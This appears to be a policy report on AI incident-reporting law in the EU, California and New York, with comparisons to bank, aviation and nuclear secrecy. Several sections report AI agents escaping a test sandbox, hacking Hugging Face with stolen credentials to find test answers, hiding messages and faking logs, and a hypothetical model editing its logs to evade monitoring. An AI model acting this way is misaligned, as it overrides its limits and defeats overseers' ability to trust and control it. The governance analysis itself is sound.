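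Most governments require less reporting than the EU. By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, that set both a deadline for reporting and a penalty for missing it.

### Two duties to report

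Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's credit, screen job applicants or help run water supplies. The provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must report any "serious incident." This means a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
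- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses. If another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a provider, the provider usually has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The same limit applies to medical devices.

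Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025 or by other adequate means.

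| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Article 55 and the code) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
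| Other serious incidents | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |
| Content | An initial report, which may be incomplete, then a complete one | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and response, then a root-cause analysis |
| Start date | August 2, 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start later | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement. Article 55 requires reports only "without undue delay," and the code sets the number of days. Under the code, the company should also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

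Authorities may learn more about why a frontier model failed than about why a credit model did. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a credit model, must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require the provider to report what the investigation found.

The evidence may also disappear. Companies must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this may be too short to trace an attack that builds up slowly. The fault in the credit card case lasted eight months, two months longer than the minimum.

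### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The "digital omnibus," a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, until December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, now start on August 2, 2028.

The duty to report under Article 73 formally began on August 2, 2026, because the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone it. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

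Some systems may escape the reporting duty for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market by the Act's start date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities. A bank that buys a credit model in early 2027 might use it for years without Article 73 applying. If a software update like the one in the credit card case then caused a fault, there might be no duty to report it unless the update counted as a significant change in design.

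The Commission also missed its August 2, 2025 deadline for issuing guidelines on the Article 73 duty, and published only a draft that September (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. It has published a template for reports under Article 55, which makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

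### Who may read a report

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. Other EU and national laws help determine what counts as confidential, so a fact does not become secret merely because it appears in an incident report.

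The Act's stated reason for this secrecy differs from that of US bank regulators. Recital 167, part of the Act's preamble, refers to "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities but does not mention whether companies will speak more openly.

Suppose that in 2028 a Dutch vendor has sold the faulty credit model to a German bank and an Austrian bank, and the German bank discovers the fault. Wrongly refusing credit may not be a serious incident in itself, but the Commission's draft guidelines count discriminatory credit scoring as one, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Suppose also that most applicants who leave the employment field blank are women caring for relatives, which could make the refusals unlawful sex discrimination.

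The German bank must tell the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor must then file its own report within 15 days. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that reports like the bank's go to the vendor and the authority at the same time, which would make it harder for a vendor to delay or shape what the authority first hears.

The report would normally go to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. Under Article 74, financial supervisors enforce the Act, as market surveillance authorities, for high-risk AI that regulated financial institutions use directly in providing financial services. A country can choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

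| Reader | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| BaFin | The vendor's report |
| European Commission | Immediate notice of the incident |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Notice of the incident, and documents they need for their work |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Anything BaFin finds that may matter for its supervision of banks |
| Authorities in other EU countries | BaFin's evaluation, if it finds a violation that extends beyond Germany |
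| Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information, if a suitable confidentiality agreement exists |
| The Austrian bank | No right to see the report |
| Refused applicants, researchers and journalists | No right to see the report |

If BaFin finds that the model breaks the rules, the vendor must correct every affected copy it has sold in the EU. This could fix the Austrian bank's model without any publication, but banks that had built similar models themselves would then learn nothing. Article 78 still leaves authorities free to issue warnings.

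The refused applicants can ask the German bank to explain the AI system's role in the decision, and they can complain to BaFin. An honest explanation might reveal that the model had classed them as unemployed. But they would need a reason to ask, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives them no right to sue over a violation.

If the vendor had built the credit system on its own general-purpose model, the report would go to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the vendor or its legal representative is based. For a Dutch vendor, that would be the authority in the Netherlands, even though the refused applicants lived in Germany.

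### What authorities must or may publish

| Material | Duty to publish |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | None |
| Counts or summaries of incident reports | None, though authorities may publish them if they protect confidential information |
| Information relevant to protecting users | Market surveillance authorities must publish what they consider relevant, while respecting commercial and professional secrecy |
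| AI Office decisions on AI systems it supervises | Names of the parties, main content and any penalties, with regard for confidential information |
| Fines on developers of general-purpose models | None in the article on fines, although the Commission informs the AI Board, a group of national representatives, as appropriate |
| Developers' safety frameworks and reports on their models | Developers that follow the code publish summaries if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

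The EU's general law on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, requires authorities to publish information that protects users. This is the closest thing to a duty to publish lessons from incidents, but each authority decides what is relevant. Under this law, BaFin could publish a de-identified account of the blank-field fault, or it could decide that correcting the vendor's model was enough.

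The duty to publish the AI Office's decisions is firmer. It covers findings of violations and companies' binding promises to change their conduct. Read literally, it also covers decisions to close a case because there was no violation. Publishing those would avoid part of the selection problem with US bank enforcement orders. But many incidents may never lead to a formal decision, and the duty does not apply to national authorities such as BaFin.

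The AI Act has no equivalent of the anonymous totals in Europe's annual aviation safety reviews. It requires the Commission to publish an evaluation of the law by August 2029, but does not require that evaluation to include incident totals.

In the best-known case so far, the public learned of the failure from the companies involved. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also told the AI Office, but this report is weak evidence of how candid companies are when they expect secrecy, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack.

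Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the Act excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. The July attack involved an unreleased model working alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attack by an unreleased model alone might not have to be reported.

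In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. A Commission spokesperson described the questions, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the press coverage. The Commission has no specific duty to publish the answers.

### Bank secrecy and the Baumeister judgment

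Financial supervisors that help oversee AI are also subject to older secrecy rules. The EU's banking directive binds everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor to professional secrecy. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. Exceptions include criminal cases and some civil proceedings after a bank has failed.

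The AI Act does not settle whether this duty also covers a report a supervisor receives in its AI role. A cautious supervisor would probably assume it does. BaFin could still publish figures on faults in credit models, though the usual risk of re-identification would apply.

The main judgment on professional secrecy concerned investment firms. Ewald Baumeister was one of many investors harmed by Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German firm that ran a pyramid scheme and became insolvent in 2005. BaFin refused his request for audit reports, internal documents and correspondence about the firm. A German court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether everything in a supervisor's file was secret.

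In June 2018, in *Baumeister* (C-15/16), the Court of Justice ruled that it was not. Information in the file is confidential if it meets both parts of a test:

1. It is not already public.
2. Its disclosure would be likely to harm the interests of whoever supplied it or of third parties, or the proper working of the supervisory system.

The Court accepted a version of the candor argument. It reasoned that supervision depends on firms and authorities trusting that confidential information will stay confidential, because otherwise they might not pass it on smoothly. But this reasoning justified secrecy only for information that met the test.

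The Court also ruled that an authority must judge whether information is confidential at the time of the request, not when it received the information. Business secrets normally stop being secret once they are five years old, unless a firm shows that the information is still an essential part of its own commercial position or someone else's. The five-year rule does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as protecting a supervisor's methods.

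Under this reasoning, the vendor's claim that its 2028 scoring method was a business secret would normally expire in 2033. The proposed US rules would keep comparable bank records closed for 25 years. But *Baumeister* does not require an authority to publish old files, or even to release everything that fails its test for confidentiality. The Court left EU countries free to protect a supervisor's entire file under national law.

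Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, so a report may no longer exist when someone requests it. If BaFin closed the case in 2029 and deleted the vendor's report, a researcher could not get it from BaFin in 2033.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Dutch authorities released more data about individual banks, while German authorities kept strict confidentiality. Deposit insurance helps explain the difference. The Netherlands used to collect money from other banks only after one had failed, but it began collecting the money in advance. The government remained the final backstop, which led to questions about the accounts of individual banks.

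Joint European banking supervision has favored the approach of the more secretive countries. In the banking union, where the ECB supervises the largest banks, legal restrictions at several levels and bureaucratic capacity have pushed practices toward confidentiality. A publication that combines data from several countries may have to satisfy all of their secrecy rules, so the strictest rules can determine what it includes.

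The same could happen with AI incidents. Article 78 gives national authorities no general veto over what the Commission publishes. Except in certain police, border and asylum cases, it does not require the Commission to consult the authority that supplied confidential information. But national law still helps determine what is confidential, and the Commission may publish less to avoid a dispute.

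### Separating reports from liability

A company that reports a failure may be giving evidence against itself. Violations of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and civil claims may follow, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has proposed separating incident reporting under the Act from liability. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest protecting Article 73 reports the way EU Regulation 376/2014 protects aviation reports.

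The argument for separation is that companies would report sooner and explain more if claimants could not use the reports against them. The objection is that victims and courts need the same facts as the regulator. A simple calculation shows the conflict. Let *D* be the damages that victims could claim, *v₁* the chance that they win if a court can see the report, and *v₀* the chance if there is no report to see. Reporting then adds this amount to the company's expected costs:

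(v₁ − v₀) × D

Suppose each of the 3,000 refused applicants could claim €500, so that *D* is €1.5 million, and the report would raise their chance of winning from 5% to 60%. The report would then cost the vendor an expected €825,000. A rule that kept the report out of court would save the vendor that sum and cost the applicants the same amount.

The applicants lose this money only if the vendor would have reported without the protection. If the vendor would otherwise have stayed silent, the applicants would have had the 5% chance anyway, and the protection at least lets the regulator correct the model. Victims therefore lose more from protection under a compulsory system such as Article 73, because many companies would report anyway to avoid a fine.

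Separation is also easier in aviation. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate passengers for injuries in an accident up to a set limit, even if it was not at fault. Passengers therefore depend less on confidential reports to prove their claims, and public accident investigations give them another source of facts. Regulation 376/2014 also mainly protects individual workers, not companies.

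People harmed by AI have fewer other ways to get information. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers deaths, injuries and damaged property, but not the refusal of a credit card. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI. In *Buccioni* (2018), the Court of Justice allowed a bank supervisor to give confidential information to someone who needed it for a civil claim, but that case involved a bank in liquidation.

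A narrower protection would keep the report and any admissions in it out of court but allow the model's logs, test results and decision records as evidence. The applicants could then use the bank's records to show that the model had treated blank fields as unemployment. They would still need to know that something had gone wrong, so this compromise would work only if the bank or the regulator had to notify them.

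This conflict mostly does not arise with near misses, because they leave no victims who need compensation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies liability protection or regulatory credit for disclosing near misses. Article 73 does not require companies to do so.

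## California and New York: confidential reports from frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report serious failures to the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws make large developers publish their safety plans, but incident reports go to officials. From 2027, California must also summarize the incidents every year without naming anyone, which the EU's AI Act does not require.

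### What developers must report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

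Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident," which means any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

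A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

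Only the deception category can include a near miss. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or the repair, and adding later findings is optional. Engineers at other companies might learn little from such a report even if they could read it.

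### Why the Hugging Face attack went unreported

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the law's first prominent test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test.

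At a legislative hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law was never meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving the developer. Whether this also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and Cal OES gave its view before the investigators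 published their findings.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed further cases of agents acting without authorization. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar cases remain private.

### Who may see a report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. It also exempts whistleblower reports and large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers normally send these summaries to Cal OES every three months, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that late amendments removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

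California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any law that limits access to public records. In SB 53, they justified the limit by saying that publishing the reports could endanger the public or interfere with the handling of an incident. They did not argue that secrecy would make developers more candid. The security argument weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw, as it does for banks, but the exemption has no end date.

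This secrecy is still looser than that of bank examinations. A bank needs permission to publish an examiner's findings, but SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own incident report. Cal OES may also pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list other developers among the recipients.

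A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards promised in its published framework, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group could check the release against the framework only because the framework was public, and it could not use a confidential incident report in this way.

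### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not mention them.

The late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which could weaken the incentive to report. Under the decision rule for reporting, with the invented numbers used earlier, a $10 million penalty for silence makes reporting worthwhile as long as the chance that the public learns the firm's name stays below 0.27. With a $1 million penalty, that limit falls to 0.18. California therefore depends more on keeping reports confidential, or on developers' willingness to obey the law, than it would have under the earlier draft.

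Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

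The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer without those duties who found faked logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law may not help if the conduct is dangerous but legal.

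The new protection covers an employee's disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it does not name Cal OES, although any member of the public may report an incident there.

### The annual reports due from January 2027

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. The agency must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review, so the annual report may leave some of those out.

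The law does not specify which statistics the annual report must include. Cal OES could divide incidents by category and by whether they involved internal use, because it collects both facts. It could not reliably count causes or repairs unless developers volunteered that information. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few frontier developers, even a short description of an incident might reveal which one had it.

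Cal OES must send its annual summary to the Legislature and the governor, but the law does not expressly require it to publish the summary. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general publish it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The public should still be able to get the summary, because the exemption from the records law covers the individual reports but not the summary. The attorney general must write a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports under similar limits.

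By early December 2026, Cal OES had opened an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency does not appear to have disclosed how many reports it has received. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

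The first report could therefore count zero incidents. That might be accurate under the law's definition but still mislead readers who took it to mean that nothing had gone wrong. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Cal OES could reduce the confusion by stating how many reports it received, how many it judged not to qualify, and why.

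### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on March 27, 2026, is closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical, and both states define catastrophic risk the same way.

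| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |

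The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Early reports give officials more time to respond, but developers will know less about what went wrong when they write them.

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks and insurers, and already requires them to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. It will also run the state's AI office, which can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will therefore report to an agency that can penalize them, whereas pilots report to NASA, which cannot. California law assigns receiving reports and penalizing developers to different agencies, but Cal OES, which receives the reports, can forward them to other state agencies.

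New York's Banking Law makes the examination records of the Department of Financial Services (DFS) confidential unless the head of the department decides that publication would serve justice and the public. The provision covers banks and other financial firms, so it probably does not apply to an AI developer's incident report. It could apply to records of the same failure if DFS examiners found it at a bank that used the developer's model. DFS staff might then hold two accounts of the same failure under different confidentiality rules.

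The RAISE Act and New York's general Freedom of Information Law would matter more for the developer's own report. The Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger someone's safety or the security of computer systems. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the governor's office said the new AI office would issue annual reports. If these reports described the causes of incidents, they could be more useful to other developers than the minimum California requires.

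### One incident under both laws

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that a model its engineers use to maintain internal software has given itself access to restricted servers and edited its activity logs to hide this. No evaluation was under way, and nobody was hurt. The developer concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and both states require it to report the incident.

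| Fact | When state officials learn it | When other developers and the public learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's name and a short account of the deception | New York by March 4, California by March 16 | No required date |
| That the model was in internal use | California by March 16 | Perhaps as part of a count in California's 2028 report |
| How the model got access, and the repair | California does not require it | No required date |
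| The developer's assessment of risk from internal use | California, normally within three months, as a summary | No required date |
| Any material change to the safety framework | On publication | Within 30 days of the change |

Another developer that gives a model similar access could remain exposed for at least ten months before California's next annual report. Even then, it might learn only that one incident of deception had occurred. To check its own systems, it would need to know which permissions the first developer's model had used and why monitoring had missed the edited logs, but not that developer's name.

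The published framework might provide a clue to the incident. If the developer added a rule that models may not edit their own logs, it would have to publish the revised framework with a justification. But it could probably describe the rule as a precaution without mentioning what happened.

If the same thing had happened in a test designed to provoke deception, California would not have required a report. This is reasonable because developers run such tests to find bad behavior and should not have to report every instance they find. The difficulty arises when a model does something in a test that the test's designers did not intend, as happened in July.

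### Proposals to report more

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor for serious incidents, which it defines narrowly as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but not the edited logs in the example, because they affected only the developer's own systems.

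Safety groups want rules that go further than California's and New York's. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a way to share lessons across the industry. It suggests trying out safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

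The July attack supports the case for independent investigation. Mission Local reported that OpenAI let outside researchers examine only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety advocacy group, said the report was good but left open what OpenAI knew and when.

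A broader duty to report would not tell the public more, because SB 53's records exemption would presumably cover the additional reports too. Advocates of open records would need a narrower exemption. California could keep a report confidential during the response to an incident, then release it with security details and trade secrets removed. That would fit the lawmakers' stated reason for secrecy. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor might also justify removing the company's name, especially for near misses that nobody else would discover.

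In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. They think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Lawmakers can do little with a few four-item reports, so the content of the form matters as well as the reporting threshold.

The state may soon revise the law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which led to recommendations in November for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to shut down dangerous models. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not mention making incident reports public. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January,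 according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would probably not change reporting until 2028.

### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

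President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is now targeting AI laws, including California's. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The administration would need a court to rule that federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law, or Congress to pass a statute that overrides it.

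Neither appears to have happened to SB 53. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, and in mid-November both Moses and the governor's office still described SB 53 as current law. Under its own terms, federal law may override it, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

California could also allow federal reporting rules to replace its own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then comply with SB 53's incident-reporting section by following the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require any report to California. New York's AI office will have a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

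Reporting to a federal agency instead of the state would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but California's annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. That summary could shrink or disappear unless the federal agency shared its reports or published a summary of its own.

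## Voluntary exchanges among AI developers

AI companies also share some failures that no law clearly requires them to report. They share some through industry groups, which keep most of the details private, and others in their own publications. The US nuclear industry has run a private exchange since 1979, and a lawsuit over its reports helped define how far a federal agency can keep voluntary submissions secret.

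### How nuclear plants share their mistakes

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that other crews might make the same mistake, but the company did not warn its customers in time. In March 1979 a valve stuck open on a reactor of the same make at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted.

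Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects accounts of equipment failures and staff errors, works out what caused them, and sends the lessons to every operator. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, also inspect and rate each plant. INPO keeps these reports and ratings from the public so that plant workers will speak candidly.

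Candor is one of several reasons the arrangement at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and each has a strong interest in the others' safety because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The industry's shared insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can also fine an operator or shut down its plant.

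The public can get the basic facts about nuclear plants without INPO. The NRC publishes its own inspection reports, and operators must file public reports on significant events, normally within 60 days. INPO's secrecy therefore mainly protects the frank commentary. A private exchange among AI developers would have no comparable public record to accompany it.

### Two court decisions on voluntary reports

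INPO gave some of its event reports to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, requested them under FOIA. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that companies must provide. It adopted an easier test for voluntary submissions, which are confidential if the supplier customarily keeps that kind of information from the public. INPO did, so the reports stayed secret even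 though it had circulated them throughout the industry.

Critical Mass objected that an agency could now help an industry avoid scrutiny by accepting voluntary submissions of information it had the power to demand. The court replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. The objection still matters for AI, because a government that relies on voluntary reports may get more candid ones, but it can also withhold them from the public more easily.

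*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) extended much of this protection to compulsory reports. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Supreme Court ruled that a company need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, though the Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. This is why it mattered in the Tesla case that NHTSA had routinely granted the company's confidentiality requests.

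FOIA applies to reports that AI companies send to federal agencies, but not to private exchanges. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. These practices set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A developer that used the channels under a promise of secrecy would probably have a good claim to Exemption 4. The claim would be weaker if the developer regularly published similar reports, because it would be harder to show that it customarily kept such reports private.

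Neither decision protects a company whose candid report becomes evidence against it, a risk that Hoefer also raises.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most detailed plan for a private exchange in AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organizations, proposed it a week after forming in July 2026. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment on August 4. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat developed it with other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

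Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft that would require members to report incidents in which an AI system accesses another organization's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. A company would still have to report an incident if its model mistook a real system for a simulated one, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

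Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts and the agent's actions and permissions. This would give investigators far more information than the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give the deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member does | Who learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organizations | The organization whose system the agent entered |
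| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data | Those customers |
| 4 business days | Sends an initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | The public |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | Not necessarily the public |

The 30-day report is the most unusual part of the plan. INPO publishes no such reports, and pilots who report to NASA never have to describe their mistakes under their own names. But the deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints," and a company's lawyers could probably find a legal constraint in almost any serious case.

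SAFE would also look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Where appropriate, it could publish tests, rules for detecting attacks and recommended settings for any organization to use, including non-members. A smaller company might get more from a ready-made test than from a long account of another organization's incident.

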